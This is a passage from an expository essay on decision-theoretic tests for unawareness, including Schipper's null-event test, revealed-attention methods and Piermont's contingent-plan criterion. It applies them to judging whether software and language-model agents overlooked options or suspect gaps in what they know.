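Schipper states the theorem for all states, but the result for unawareness must be restricted to states whose vocabulary covers E. At B, both events are null for any buyer, but B is not in the event of being unaware of a lawsuit, because that event's base is the rich space.

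One direction of the theorem follows almost directly from the assumptions, since an agent that ignores payoffs outside its own space will be indifferent to stakes on events outside that space. The other direction matters more to an observer because it rules out every aware agent that cares about anything.

The case of the overconfident investor in *A partial-state space model of unawareness* cannot arise in the structures of Heifetz and colleagues, who originally defined unawareness through knowledge. Their truth condition excludes false beliefs, and an aware agent in these structures always knows what it does not know, so the case is not a counterexample to their definition.

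In *Awareness Logic*, Belardinelli and Rendsvig (2020) make a different criticism, that the model represents both uncertainty and unawareness with a single device, the set of states the agent considers possible. They construct an equivalent model that represents the two separately. They also point out that the original model does not determine what an agent's uncertainty would be about an issue it is unaware of. Likewise, when the test finds that the buyer is unaware of a possible lawsuit, the result does not show how likely the buyer would think a lawsuit if one came to mind.

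### The three contracts

Schipper illustrates the test by adding a third contract to the two described earlier. Under contract 3, the seller is responsible for the lawsuit, but the buyer pays the seller compensation if there is no lawsuit.

| Contract | L (lawsuit) | N (no lawsuit) | B (blank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 80 | 100 |

Contract 1 places a stake on the lawsuit happening, and contract 3 places the same stake on it not happening. Suppose the buyer's utility is linear in money and an aware buyer assigns probability p to the lawsuit. To that buyer, contract 1 is worth 100 − 20p and contract 3 is worth 100 − 20(1 − p). The table gives the values for several buyers.

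| Buyer | Contract 1 | Contract 2 | Contract 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aware, p = 0 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Aware, p = 0.3 | 94 | 100 | 86 |
| Aware, p = 0.5 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Aware, p = 1 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Unaware | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A buyer who has ruled out a lawsuit is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 but prefers contract 2 to contract 3, which would cost that buyer 20 for certain. Only the unaware buyer is indifferent among all three. If an aware buyer assigns probability p to a lawsuit, the expected value of contract 2 differs from that of contract 1 by 20p and from that of contract 3 by 20(1 − p). These differences add up to 20, so at least one is 10 or more.

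Comparing only contracts 1 and 3 would not be enough, because a buyer who thinks a lawsuit exactly as likely as not is indifferent between them, just as an unaware buyer is. *Revealed Unawareness* (Schipper, 2010) proposes a related criterion. Two disjoint events are exchangeable if swapping the prizes placed on them leaves the agent indifferent, and an agent is unaware of an event exactly when every pair of disjoint events with the same expressive power is exchangeable. For the lawsuit, this criterion has the same problem unless the pairs include E and the impossible event. Swapping the prizes on that pair changes only what the agent receives on E, as in the comparison between contracts 1 and 2.

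The example also depends on Schipper setting all three payoffs in B at 100, the status quo value, so that a buyer who does not have lawsuits in mind sees no difference between the contracts. Such a buyer would understandably overlook contract 1's clause about a lawsuit. Contract 3's compensation is harder to overlook because it is due in the ordinary course of events. Someone who reads "the buyer pays 20 unless there is a lawsuit" might skip the exception and see a charge of 20. The payoff in B would then be 80, and the buyer would choose exactly like one who gives the lawsuit probability zero.

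*A Note on Unawareness and Zero Probability* (Li, 2008) distinguishes pure unawareness from partial unawareness, which helps to explain this problem. Suppose that Bob is unaware of earthquakes and considers a bet that pays 10 if it rains and costs 10 if it does not. Under pure unawareness, Bob thinks the bet pays 10 whenever it rains, and he makes no assumption about earthquakes. Under partial unawareness, he implicitly assumes that there will be no earthquake. A buyer who reads contract 3 as a charge of 20 resembles Bob under partial unawareness, because the buyer takes for granted that there will be no lawsuit.

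Schipper notes that in Ahn and Ergin's (2010) model of framing, an agent can completely overlook an event without overlooking its negation. The null-event test would classify that agent as aware. To test for unawareness in Schipper's sense, the tester needs a stake on ¬E that leaves the payoff in B unchanged. Such a stake may be hard to write when ¬E is the normal course of events.

### How large a reaction an aware agent must show

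The lower bound of 10 is an instance of a general result. Let x and y be two prizes, with x the better one, and let Δ = u(x) − u(y) be the stake. For any background act g, an aware agent that maximises expected utility values

- x_E g above y_E g by μ(E) × Δ, and
- x_¬E g above y_¬E g by μ(¬E) × Δ.

For an aware agent, the two probabilities add up to one, so the two gaps add up to the stake, Δ, and the larger gap is at least Δ/2. An unaware agent values the two acts in each pair equally, because they yield the same outcomes in its own space, so both gaps are zero.

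This result also shows that any bonus below half the stake is small enough for Savage's method of detecting indifference. Suppose the buyer chooses between contract 1 with a bonus of 5, paid in every state, and contract 2 with no bonus. An aware buyer takes contract 1 only if p is at most 1/4. If contract 3 replaces contract 2, an aware buyer takes contract 1 only if p is at least 3/4. An unaware buyer takes the bonus both times, which no aware buyer does.

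The guarantee weakens if the tester divides the possibilities more finely. With three mutually exclusive events (a patent lawsuit, some other lawsuit and no lawsuit) and a separate stake on each, an aware agent might show a gap of only a third of the stake on each event. Testing one event against its negation is better, and one such pair is enough because an agent aware of one event is also aware of every other event with the same base space.

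The test keeps the extra clauses of contract 1 and contract 3 separate, although in theory one comparison using a contract with both clauses would be enough. That contract would yield 80 in L, 80 in N and 100 in B, so every aware buyer would value it at 80 and an unaware buyer would value it at 100. But a reader could easily see that it costs 20 whatever happens, without thinking about lawsuits in any detail, and the payoff in B would then be 80 as well. Separate contracts also show which way an aware buyer leans.

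### Why one pair of prizes can be enough

An event is null only if the agent is indifferent for all acts f, g and h, and no tester can offer all of them. The theorem in *Preference-Based Unawareness* needs indifference for all acts because it assumes so little about preferences. For example, a buyer with complete and transitive preferences might be indifferent between 80 and 100 if there is a lawsuit, but not between 0 and 100.

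*Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* assumes more. It uses Anscombe and Aumann's version of the theory, in which acts can yield lotteries with known odds as well as definite prizes. At each awareness level, preferences must satisfy six conditions:

- Order: the agent can rank any two acts, and the rankings are transitive.
- Continuity: if f is better than g and g is better than h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse.
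- Independence: mixing two acts with the same third act, in the same proportion, does not reverse their ranking.
- Nondegeneracy: the agent strictly prefers some act to another.
- State independence: if the agent prefers one prize to another in some state, it prefers it in every state that matters.
- Confined extensionality: only payoffs in the agent's own space count.

Schipper proves that preferences satisfy these conditions exactly when, for each space S, there are a utility function u_S and a probability measure μ_S on S such that an agent reasoning in S ranks acts by

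Σ μ_S(ω)u_S(f(ω)),

where the sum runs over the states ω in S only. If the vocabulary of S does not cover E, then μ_S(E) is undefined.

Under these conditions, the test needs only a single pair of prizes, rather than all f, g and h. If the agent prefers getting x for sure to getting y for sure, then by state independence it prefers x to y in every state that matters. If the agent is aware of E, some state in E or in ¬E matters. Replacing x with y throughout the event containing that state makes the act worse in that state and better in none, so the agent prefers the original act. So if an agent is indifferent to the replacement on E and also to the replacement on ¬E, it must be unaware of E.

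The test then needs three comparisons:

1. x for certain against y for certain, where the agent should prefer x.
2. x_E g against y_E g, where an unaware agent is indifferent.
3. x_¬E g against y_¬E g, where an unaware agent is again indifferent.

The first comparison is a positive control, one the agent should react to, and it shows that the test can detect a reaction. The buyer, for example, could choose between a contract that pays 100 in every state and one that pays 80 in every state. Without this control, an agent that does not care about the prizes would look unaware of everything.

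The observer needs to know only that the agent's choices satisfy the six conditions, not the agent's beliefs, tastes or awareness level in advance. But this is a strong assumption. Suppose a lawsuit would bankrupt the buyer and creditors would take any money. The buyer would then be indifferent between 80 and 100 in L. If the buyer were also certain of a lawsuit, both gaps would be zero, and the test would classify this well-informed buyer as unaware.

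Less extreme violations of state independence shrink the gaps without removing them. If the difference between the prizes is worth a in L and b in N, the gaps are pa and (1 − p)b, and the larger gap is at least ab/(a + b). This bound is 10, as before, when a = b = 20, but only about 1.8 when a = 2 and b = 20. In the second case, a buyer with p = 10/11 would show a gap of that size on both stakes.

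Utility and beliefs must also stay the same from one comparison to the next. A buyer might think a lawsuit impossible when comparing contracts 1 and 2, but certain when comparing contracts 2 and 3. This buyer would be indifferent both times while thinking about lawsuits throughout. The half-stake result fails because the two probabilities come from different beliefs and no longer add up to one. Schipper allows a different utility function at each awareness level, so tastes may change when awareness grows, but all three comparisons must take place at the same level.

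### Unawareness and probability zero

When offered the contracts, a buyer who gives the lawsuit probability zero chooses differently from one who is unaware of it. Yet many readers of this literature regard unawareness as "often nothing but another name for 0-probability belief", according to a referee Schipper quotes. Schipper does prove, however, that probabilities alone can represent both buyers' choices, as long as they are assigned to the states in all the spaces.

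For this representation, Schipper puts L, N and B into one "flattened" state space and gives probability zero to every state outside the agent's own space. An aware buyer has probability p on L, 1 − p on N and zero on B. An unaware buyer has probability one on B and zero on L and N. Contracts 1, 2 and 3 all pay 100 in B, so the unaware buyer is indifferent among them. Schipper calls this representation impersonal expected utility and shows that it exists under the same six conditions as the original, so we cannot distinguish the two representations by observing choices between acts.

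Schipper still argues that probability zero by itself cannot model unawareness. The unaware buyer and a buyer who has ruled out a lawsuit both assign zero probability to L, so this does not distinguish them. Only the unaware buyer assigns zero probability to both E and ¬E. This requires ¬E to be {N} and not the complement {N, B}, which has probability one. Identifying the negation depends on the spaces and projections of the awareness structure, which the flattened space has discarded.

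The flattened model also misrepresents what the agent thinks. Heifetz and colleagues note that merging the spaces while keeping the same sets of possible states makes the agent deluded at some states. In L, for example, the unaware buyer considers only B possible, but in the flattened model B is a different state from L. The flattened model is also a standard state space, so the theorem of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini applies again.

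Schipper also objects that an unaware agent could not use these impersonal probabilities and remain unaware. To think "I give this event probability zero because I am unaware of it", the agent would need to have the event in mind. Agents in ordinary expected-utility theory may not actually calculate with the probabilities that a theorist assigns to them, but they could. The objection matters to someone who wants to infer from the choices what the agent has in mind, but it has little force for someone who only wants to predict choices at a fixed awareness level, because the predictions are identical.

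Li finds a further difference in behaviour, which appears only after the agent learns what it was missing. An urn contains red, black and white balls, but Alex is unaware of the red ones because he is colour-blind and sees red as black. He is indifferent between not betting and a bet that pays 10 on black and loses 10 on white, so he considers black and white equally likely. When he finds out about the red balls, he realises that what he called black included red. He still gives white a probability of 1/2, but he now divides the other half between black and red. If he divides it equally, he considers black half as likely as white.

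If Alex had instead known about the red balls but given them probability zero, learning that there were some would not change the relative odds of black and white. Li uses the standard account of updating, in which two events keep their relative likelihood if both have positive probability before and after the news. Li concludes that a discovery can reverse an agent's preference between bets on familiar events if the agent was unaware of what it discovered, but not if the agent had only given it probability zero.

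A theorist can still reproduce these reversals by using probability zero. The model places the states Alex has in mind before and after the discovery side by side and gives the later ones probability zero at first. Li's reservation is that the two sets of beliefs are then unrelated, so the model doesn't restrict how Alex's beliefs change.

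## Can the test find an option the agent has missed, or a gap it suspects?

The null-event test concerns events, which are facts about the world that the agent does not choose, but an evaluator often wants to know about options. Suppose a software agent deletes a file by mistake and starts rewriting it from memory, although a restore command on the same machine would bring it back in seconds. The evaluator wants to know whether the agent considered the command and rejected it, or never considered it.

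Schipper's theorem does not address this question directly. In an awareness structure, a buyer who is unaware of lawsuits may misjudge what a contract yields, but can always see that the contract is on offer. The tester also cannot detect a missed option by adding it to the list. Piermont (2017) points out in *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice* that someone answering a question about two phones can hardly be unaware of either one.

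### Betting on whether a tool exists

To apply the test, the tester has to turn the option into an event. Let T be the event that some tool on the machine can restore deleted files. The tester can attach one stake to T and another to ¬T, as with the lawsuit. Suppose neither stake changes the agent's choices, but the positive control does. If the theorem's assumptions hold, the agent is unaware of T. It then can't have been considering whether to use such a tool, so the result reveals an option the agent missed.

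A negative result is much less informative. The agent may have considered the restore command and rejected it. It may suspect that such a tool exists without knowing which one it is. Or it may know the command well but fail to connect it with the file it just deleted, like agents that read about a solution and do not use it. In each case the agent has a view about T, so at least one of the stakes will affect its choices.

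An agent can bet sensibly on an event and still miss an option that depends on it, because a bet states its own payoffs. An agent offered "100 if a restore tool exists, 80 if not" needs only an opinion on whether one exists, but to use the tool it must work out for itself that running it would solve the present problem. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) describe a colonial governor in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. People began to breed cobras to collect it, some escaped, and the city ended up with more cobras than before. They suggest that an agent that neglects a variable's causal influence can be interpreted as unaware of the variable, or at least of its relevance. The governor may well have known that people can breed snakes. If so, he could have bet sensibly on whether anyone in the city did, and still not foreseen that the bounty would lead people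 to do it.

The tester might instead offer a bet that the agent will run the restore command. This is closer to what the evaluator wants to know, but the agent controls the outcome, and a prize for running the command gives it a reason to do so. The bet would therefore change the behaviour the tester is trying to measure.

### Inferring attention from a changing menu

Economists have another method for finding options an agent has missed, which uses no bets. Under the usual approach to revealed preference, an agent that picks y when x is available prefers y to x. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) points out that this inference assumes the agent considered x. Someone who reads only the first page of search results may pick y because x was on the second page. An agent's consideration set is the set of available options it actually compares.

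In their model, the agent faces a menu S, considers a subset Γ(S) of it, and chooses the best option in Γ(S) according to a fixed ranking. An outside observer knows the menu and the choice, but not the ranking or Γ(S). The observer needs one assumption about attention:

if x is not in Γ(S), then Γ(S without x) = Γ(S).

Masatlioglu and colleagues call a pattern of attention an attention filter if removing an option the agent was not considering does not change which other options it considers.

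Suppose the agent chooses x from a menu, but chooses something else once y is removed. If it had not been considering y, removing y would have left its consideration set unchanged, and x would still have been the best option in it. So the agent must have considered y, and since it chose x over y when both were available, it prefers x to y.

Suppose there are three ways to recover the deleted file: the restore command (A), rewriting the file from memory (B) and downloading an old copy (C). The tester can disable any of them without telling the agent. The agent chooses A when all three are available, C when only A and C are, and B when only A and B are.

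1. Removing B changes the choice from A to C. The agent therefore considered B in the full menu and prefers A to B.
2. Removing C changes the choice from A to B. The agent therefore considered C in the full menu and prefers A to C.
3. From A and C, the agent chooses C, although it prefers A. It would have chosen A if it had considered it, so it overlooked A.
4. From A and B, the agent chooses B, although it prefers A. It overlooked A here too.

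The agent likes the restore command best, but an observer who looked only at the pairs would see it lose both times and conclude that the agent liked it least. The choices do not show how the agent ranks B and C. Even if it picks B when only those two are available, it may not have considered C.

Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest how this pattern could arise. One option is hard to find, and the agent searches thoroughly only when the obvious options are hard to choose between. Our agent might look through the manual only when it is torn between rewriting the file and downloading an old copy. If either of those is missing, the other looks good enough and the agent never finds the restore command.

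The inferences can also form chains. In another of their examples, a customer visits only the first aisle of a supermarket, which holds two products. When w, x, y and z are all in stock, the first aisle holds y and z, and the customer buys z. When y sells out, x takes its place and the customer buys x. When z sells out as well, w moves into the first aisle and the customer buys w. The first change shows that the customer prefers z to y, and the second shows that they prefer x to z. So they prefer x to y, even though they never buy x while y is in stock. Counting how often an agent picks each tool could mislead an evaluator in the same way.

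### When changing the menu reveals nothing

The method works only when choices look inconsistent. If a single ranking of all the options can explain every choice, the agent may have considered every option, or it may have considered only the ones it chose. Masatlioglu and colleagues accept that choices alone cannot distinguish these cases. If an agent rewrites the file from memory whether or not the restore command is available, the observer cannot tell whether it considered the command.

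The method cannot detect an option that the agent never notices, which is a serious limitation for an evaluator. To show that an agent overlooked an option in one menu, the observer needs evidence that the agent prefers that option to its choice, and this evidence can only come from menus in which the agent notices the option. The bet on T can sometimes detect such an option, because it does not require the agent to have used the tool before.

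Masatlioglu and colleagues mention other data that can help, including eye-tracking, brain imaging and records of what online shoppers look at. For a software agent, the obvious source is a log of the files it opened and the commands it tried. If the log shows that the agent read about the restore command before it started rewriting the file, the observer has some independent evidence that the agent paid attention to it.

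A stronger assumption, that the agent always considers at least two options, can also help. The agent then considers both options in every pair, so its choices from pairs reveal its whole ranking. But this assumption rules out the choices in the file example. The agent would prefer both B and C to A, so it could not choose A from the full menu, where it would also be considering B or C.

The attention filter holds for a shopper who overlooks a computer without realising it, since the shopper will not notice when that computer is no longer sold. It also holds for someone who always considers the first ten search results in a fixed order, or who decides rationally which options are worth inspecting. It can fail when options compete for attention. On a crowded shelf, removing one unnoticed product may make another easier to see.

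Crowding is a concern with language models, which often receive their tools as a list of descriptions in the prompt. Deleting one description shortens the prompt and moves everything after it. If this changes how the model treats the remaining tools, its choice may change even though it had ignored the deleted tool. The observer would then wrongly conclude that the model had considered the deleted tool.

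The model also assumes that the agent's ranking is fixed. In the attraction effect, which is well documented in marketing research, people choose x over y until the seller adds a decoy, an inferior version of y, and then they choose y. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest that the decoy may draw attention to y, but they acknowledge that it may instead give people a reason to choose y. In that case, people considered both x and y all along, and the change in the menu altered their evaluation. Some data can still refute the model. If one change of menu reveals that the agent prefers A to B and another reveals that it prefers B to A, no fixed ranking combined with an attention filter can explain its choices.

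A language model can make different choices when given the same prompt, so an observer must compare choice frequencies and needs a theory of how attention affects them. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) studies two such theories, in which the agent may overlook attributes, such as a phone's screen size, rather than whole options. In one example, the agent attends to one attribute with probability 0.6 and to another with probability 0.9. Option x is best on the first, y is best on the second, and z is worst on both.

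| Rule | x | y | z | None of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative: only first place on an attribute earns credit | 3% | 18% | 1% | 78% |
| Additive: credit depends on full rank and is averaged | 30% | 32.5% | 12.5% | 25% |

Basu Mallik and colleagues prove that, under either rule, the choice frequencies determine the attention probabilities uniquely. But the observer has to know which rule the agent follows, and the table shows how much the result depends on the rule. The observer also has to control which attributes the agent sees, which is easier to do in a prompt than in a shop.

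### Which options language models retrieve and contact

When a user asks an open question, the model produces the options itself, so the tester has no menu to shorten. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six models to recommend up to five brands in each of five product categories. They repeated each request 40 times per model, with web search off. Some brands, such as DeWalt for cordless drills, appeared in every list. The models never named Craftsman drills or L.L.Bean hiking jackets, although both brands are well established.

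The researchers then added more detail to the prompts. Some described what a customer needed, such as a tough, affordable jacket for a teacher to wear on school field trips. Others used language from the brands' own marketing, without the brand name.

| Prompt | Lists naming Craftsman | Lists naming L.L.Bean |
|---|---|---|
| Product category only | 0% | 0% |
| Customer's needs | 35.4% | 5.4% |
| The brand's own marketing language | 81.3% | 88.5% |

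The models had some knowledge of both brands, so a missing concept does not explain why the brands were absent from the first lists. A bet on the event "L.L.Bean makes hiking jackets" would probably have affected the models' choices, even though they never named the brand when recommending jackets. However, the figures measure which brands the models recommended, which may differ from those they considered. A model limited to five names may have retrieved a sixth and left it out.

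In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied agents that did receive a menu. Language-model agents in a simulated market searched for restaurants or contractors on behalf of customers, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and placed orders. However many businesses the search returned, most models contacted only a small fraction of them. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which contacted them all.

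Longer lists reduced consumer welfare, measured as the value of the orders that met customers' needs minus the prices paid. In one of the restaurant markets, moving from three search results to a hundred reduced it by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may cope better with long lists.

The messages are the kind of extra data that Masatlioglu and colleagues recommend, but they are an imperfect record of attention because an agent may read a restaurant's description, judge it unsuitable and not write to it. Bansal and colleagues suspect that some models, such as GPT-4.1, were good at guessing which businesses to contact.

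They also found that every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which gave fast sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage over good ones. If an agent always accepted the first proposal and the sellers always replied in the same order, its choices would be consistent, as if it preferred fast sellers. Changing the menu would not show whether the agent had compared the later proposals with the first or ignored them.

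### Decision processes with unknown actions

An agent that suspects it is missing an option can look for one. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) analyses this situation by extending the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly. In each state, the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state with some probability. In the extended model, the agent knows only some of the available actions, but it can take a special "explore" action that may reveal a new one.

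The model does not specify what exploring consists of. It might be thinking for a chess player, or pressing buttons for someone with a new video game. Halpern and colleagues imagine a large space of potential actions, of which only a few are useful. For a mathematician looking for a proof, the potential actions are a subset of all English texts, because one can describe any proof technique in English. A language model can similarly produce any command as a string of text, so if it misses an option, it has failed to find the useful string.

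The results depend on the discovery probability D(t), the chance that the t-th attempt reveals an action when one remains to be found and all earlier attempts have failed. Suppose that D(t) = 1/(t + 1)². The first attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9, and so on. The chance that the agent is still missing the action after t attempts is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)).

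This is 75% after one attempt and about 50.5% after a hundred. It approaches 50% without reaching it, so an agent that explored forever would still have an even chance of never finding the action.

More generally, suppose no single attempt is certain to succeed. Then a method that guarantees the agent will learn to act almost as well as possible exists if and only if the sum D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + … is infinite. The method's speed depends on how quickly the sum grows. It is efficient if the discovery probability is constant, as when the agent tries potential actions at random from a finite list. The commands installed on a machine form such a list, so an agent that samples them will probably find the restore command before long.

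The impossibility result holds even if the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and knows its reward. Halpern and colleagues give the example of proving that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science. A mathematician can know how valuable a proof would be without having any idea how it goes. Similarly, an agent may be certain that some tool can restore its file and still be unable to name one. A bet on T would show that the agent is aware of T, but the agent still couldn't choose the tool.

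Exploration is evidence that an agent suspects a gap. An agent that is unaware of its own unawareness has no reason to explore, and Halpern and colleagues say it can simply ignore the missing actions. But an agent that isn't exploring may have done so earlier. Their method stops exploring once the discovery probabilities of the failed attempts add up to ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the acceptable risk of failure. With one state, a constant discovery probability of 0.1 and a risk of 5%, the agent stops after 44 failed attempts. It then behaves like an agent that never suspected a gap, so an evaluator needs the whole record of its choices to distinguish the two.

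### Events the agent suspects but cannot describe

An agent never knows that it is unaware of a specific event, but it can suspect that it has overlooked something. In Piermont's example, it makes sense to say "there is something I am unaware of" but not "I know I am unaware of a quantum computer". Awareness structures have no obvious way to represent the suspicion, and in 2017 Piermont described how to include it in models with several state spaces as an open problem.

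An agent's suspicion that it has missed something affects its choices, and so can affect the result of the null-event test. *A behavioral definition of unforeseen contingencies* (Kochov, 2018) models an agent that is aware of its own unawareness, so every unforeseen event in the model is non-null. The test would therefore classify the agent as aware of events it has not foreseen.

This could happen with the buyer from the earlier examples. Suppose contract 1 contains an unfamiliar legal clause that costs the buyer 20 if there is a lawsuit, and contract 3 contains a different unfamiliar clause that costs the buyer 20 if there is none. The buyer has never thought of a lawsuit and does not realise that the clauses concern the same event. Being cautious, the buyer gives each clause a 10% chance of costing 20, and so values contracts 1 and 3 at 98 each. Contract 2, which has no such clause, is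 worth 100. The buyer therefore prefers contract 2 to each of the others and, under the test, counts as aware of the lawsuit.

A tester who measured the two gaps would find that they add up to only 4, whereas for an aware buyer who maximises expected utility they add up to the full stake of 20. A more nervous buyer, who gave each clause an 80% chance of costing 20, would show gaps that add up to 32. But a total other than 20 does not by itself identify suspicion, because ambiguity can also push the total above 20. Suppose a buyer has thought of the lawsuit, believes its probability is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6, and judges each contract by the worst case. The gaps are then 12 and 16, which add up to 28.

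Kochov's main contribution is to separate unforeseen events from ambiguous ones, which requires observing choices over time. In Piermont's summary of a 2015 version of the work, the agent ranks plans that pay out over several periods, and the observer looks at hedges, which are combinations where a loss in one place cancels a gain in another. An event counts as foreseen if betting on it does not spoil an otherwise perfect hedge. An agent that cannot forecast what an action would yield if the event occurred cannot rely on the payoffs to cancel.

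If the agent can ask questions, they may reveal the difference more directly. Suppose a software agent is preparing to upgrade a company's database and finds a setting it has not used before. If it understands the setting but is unsure whether it will be needed, it might ask how often the problem the setting guards against occurs. If the agent had not foreseen that problem, it would have to ask what the setting does. If it could not ask, it might leave the setting alone or choose an upgrade it could reverse.

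Karni and Vierø (2017), in *Awareness Of Unawareness*, instead let an act yield an outcome labelled "something the agent is unaware of". The agent can assign a probability to discovering such an outcome and a utility to the outcome itself, even though it cannot describe it.

This suggests how the null-event test might detect a suspected gap. The agent first lists every outcome it can think of, and the tester then attaches stakes to an outcome not on the list occurring. The tester can settle the bet later by checking whether the actual outcome is on the list. The agent will react to the stakes if it suspects a gap and ignore them if it believes its list is complete. A reaction would show that the agent suspects something is missing, but not what.

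The database agent could reveal the same attitude by what it pays for. Suppose one backup covers every failure on the agent's list, and a more expensive one covers any failure. If the agent gives a 5% chance to an unlisted failure that would cost 200, and cares only about expected cost, it should pay up to 10 extra for the general backup. It might also pay for a search of past incident reports, if it expects the search to reveal failures it could then prevent. An agent that thinks its list is complete would not pay extra for the general backup or pay for the search.

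Piermont objects that models of this kind require the observer to know in advance exactly what the agent can describe. They also require structural assumptions about how the agent weighs outcomes it cannot describe. Asking the agent to list outcomes partly meets the first requirement, but a language model may leave out an outcome it could easily have described.

### Refusing every contingent plan

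Piermont's own approach avoids naming what the agent has missed. Suppose Hal wants a phone in six months and must tell his mother today which one to buy. If he is unsure about future prices, he can tell her to buy phone x if it costs less than a certain amount, and otherwise phone y. Instructions that specify a choice for every situation that may arise are called a contingent plan. But if Hal suspects that a better phone he has never heard of may come out, no instructions will be good enough, because he cannot name that phone.

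According to Piermont, an agent shows that it suspects it has missed something when it would rather pay to postpone the decision than commit to any contingent plan. Ordinary uncertainty can explain why an agent wants to keep its options open, but not why it refuses to commit when it may write whatever plan it likes.

In a model with finitely many states, an agent that is aware of every option can list everything it might learn by the time of the decision and, for each case, name an option at least as good as any other it will then know of. This plan does what the agent would have done anyway, so waiting has no advantage. An agent that rejects every plan must think that it may learn of an option it cannot name today, so it knows that it may be unaware of something.

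To measure how strong the suspicion is, the tester asks the agent for its best plan and the smallest payment it would accept to be bound by that plan, which would be zero for a fully aware agent. The tester then draws an amount at random. If it is at least what the agent asked for, the agent receives the amount drawn and must follow the plan. Otherwise, the agent decides later. The agent does best by answering honestly, because its answer determines whether it is bound but not how much it receives.

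This method shows what an agent suspects, which may differ from what it has missed. In one of Piermont's examples, the agent is aware of every option that exists but rejects every plan because it thinks there may be another option. The opposite error is more dangerous. If Hal is unaware of the best phone and doesn't suspect that it exists, he will commit to a plan that leaves it out. The null-event test is most useful with an unsuspecting agent like this, provided that the tester already knows what to ask about.

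The tester could ask the database agent on Monday for complete instructions for Friday's upgrade, covering every error message and test result it can anticipate. If the agent is only uncertain about the test results, it should be willing to let another program carry out the instructions. An agent that suspects a gap would give up something, perhaps part of its computing budget, to make the decisions itself on Friday. If it could search in the meantime, it would look for problems and remedies missing from its instructions, whereas an agent that is only uncertain would look for information about those already included.

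An agent may refuse a plan for reasons other than a suspected gap. Piermont notes that it may want to wait if it fears that a court will not enforce the contract, because it cannot prove what it knew when the plan took effect. A complete plan is also hard to write, and the agent may doubt that it has written it correctly. A language model may have learned from its training to postpone commitments or ask for confirmation whatever the task. The tester can check for this habit by offering the same delay in a simple game that lists every move, so that there is nothing left to discover. An agent that pays to wait there too is probably not reacting to a suspected gap.

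Telling an agent about one missed option can make it suspect there are more. Piermont illustrates this with a contract in which Hal's mother hires him to write a program. Hal knows two programming languages, and his mother knows that a third would suit the job better in some circumstances. If she mentions it, Hal may realise how much he does not know, expect to discover better uses for his summer, and turn down a contract that would have benefited them both.

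In Piermont's numerical version, an employer can earn an expected 3 by offering a contract that uses only options the worker already knows. A contract that uses a new option would give the employer 4 and make the worker at least as well off in every state. But once the worker hears of the new option, he expects more from waiting and demands better terms. That would leave the employer with only 2.5, so the employer does not reveal the new option.

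## Does posing the test make the agent aware?

The employer in Piermont's example can say nothing about the new option. But a tester who offers a bet on an event has to describe the event in some way, and the description may make the agent think of it. A buyer who had never thought of a lawsuit may think of one after reading a contract that says who pays for it, and will then react to the stakes like any aware buyer.

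Schipper's theory assumes that facing an act never changes an agent's awareness level. He concedes that this may be unrealistic, for instance when someone reads the fine print of an insurance contract and finds risks that had never occurred to them. Ordinary decision theory makes the same assumption, but as Schipper notes in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, it is less of a problem there because the theory has only one small world of states. When awareness can vary, testing whether an agent is unaware of something may make the agent aware of it.

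Reading a contract can make an unaware buyer aware, but it seems unlikely to make an aware buyer unaware. Exposure to the test therefore mostly causes the tester to miss unawareness rather than to find it where there is none. If a buyer reads contracts that describe the lawsuit in plain words and still ignores both stakes, exposure cannot explain the result.

Becoming aware of the lawsuit halfway through the test causes a different error. Suppose the buyer compares contracts 1 and 2, misses the clause about the lawsuit and is indifferent. Contract 3 then makes the buyer think of a lawsuit, and the buyer prefers contract 2 to contract 3. A buyer who had ruled out a lawsuit from the start would make the same choices. The tester can distinguish the two by offering contracts 1 and 2 again. The buyer who had ruled out a lawsuit is still indifferent, but the newly aware buyer now prefers contract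 2.

### A choice cycle that occurs only once

Schipper describes a more general sign that the agent became aware during the test. The agent prefers f to g, g to h, and h to f, which no fixed ranking can explain. For example, let f be contract 1 with a bonus of 5 in every state, and let g be contract 2. Let h also make the seller responsible for the lawsuit, but with a fee of 2 and a prominent first page about lawsuits. Suppose the buyer, once aware of the possible lawsuit, gives it a 50% chance.

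| Contract | Value to the unaware buyer | Value to the aware buyer |
|---|---|---|
| f: contract 1 plus a bonus of 5 | 105 | 95 |
| g: contract 2 | 100 | 100 |
| h: contract 2 minus a fee of 2 | 98 | 98 |

1. The tester offers f and g. The buyer has no thought of lawsuits and takes f.
2. The tester offers g and h. The first page of h brings lawsuits to mind, and the buyer takes g.
3. The tester offers h and f. The buyer now sees the risk in f and takes h.
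4. The tester offers f and g again, and this time the buyer takes g.

The cycle does not recur, because the aware buyer's ranking (g, then h, then f) is as consistent as the unaware buyer's was. Schipper allows one exception, in which the buyer faces another act between the third and fourth steps that brings a further event to mind and makes f attractive again.

A one-time cycle shows that the buyer became aware of something, but Schipper points out that without further assumptions it does not show what. A tester who wrote contract h can make a good guess, but also has to consider whether h changed the buyer's beliefs instead. A buyer who was already aware that a lawsuit was possible and gave it a 10% chance would value f at 103 and choose it over g. If the first page of h persuaded this buyer that the chance was 50%, the same cycle would follow. The description in h should therefore give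 no information about how likely the event is.

### Making an agent unaware again

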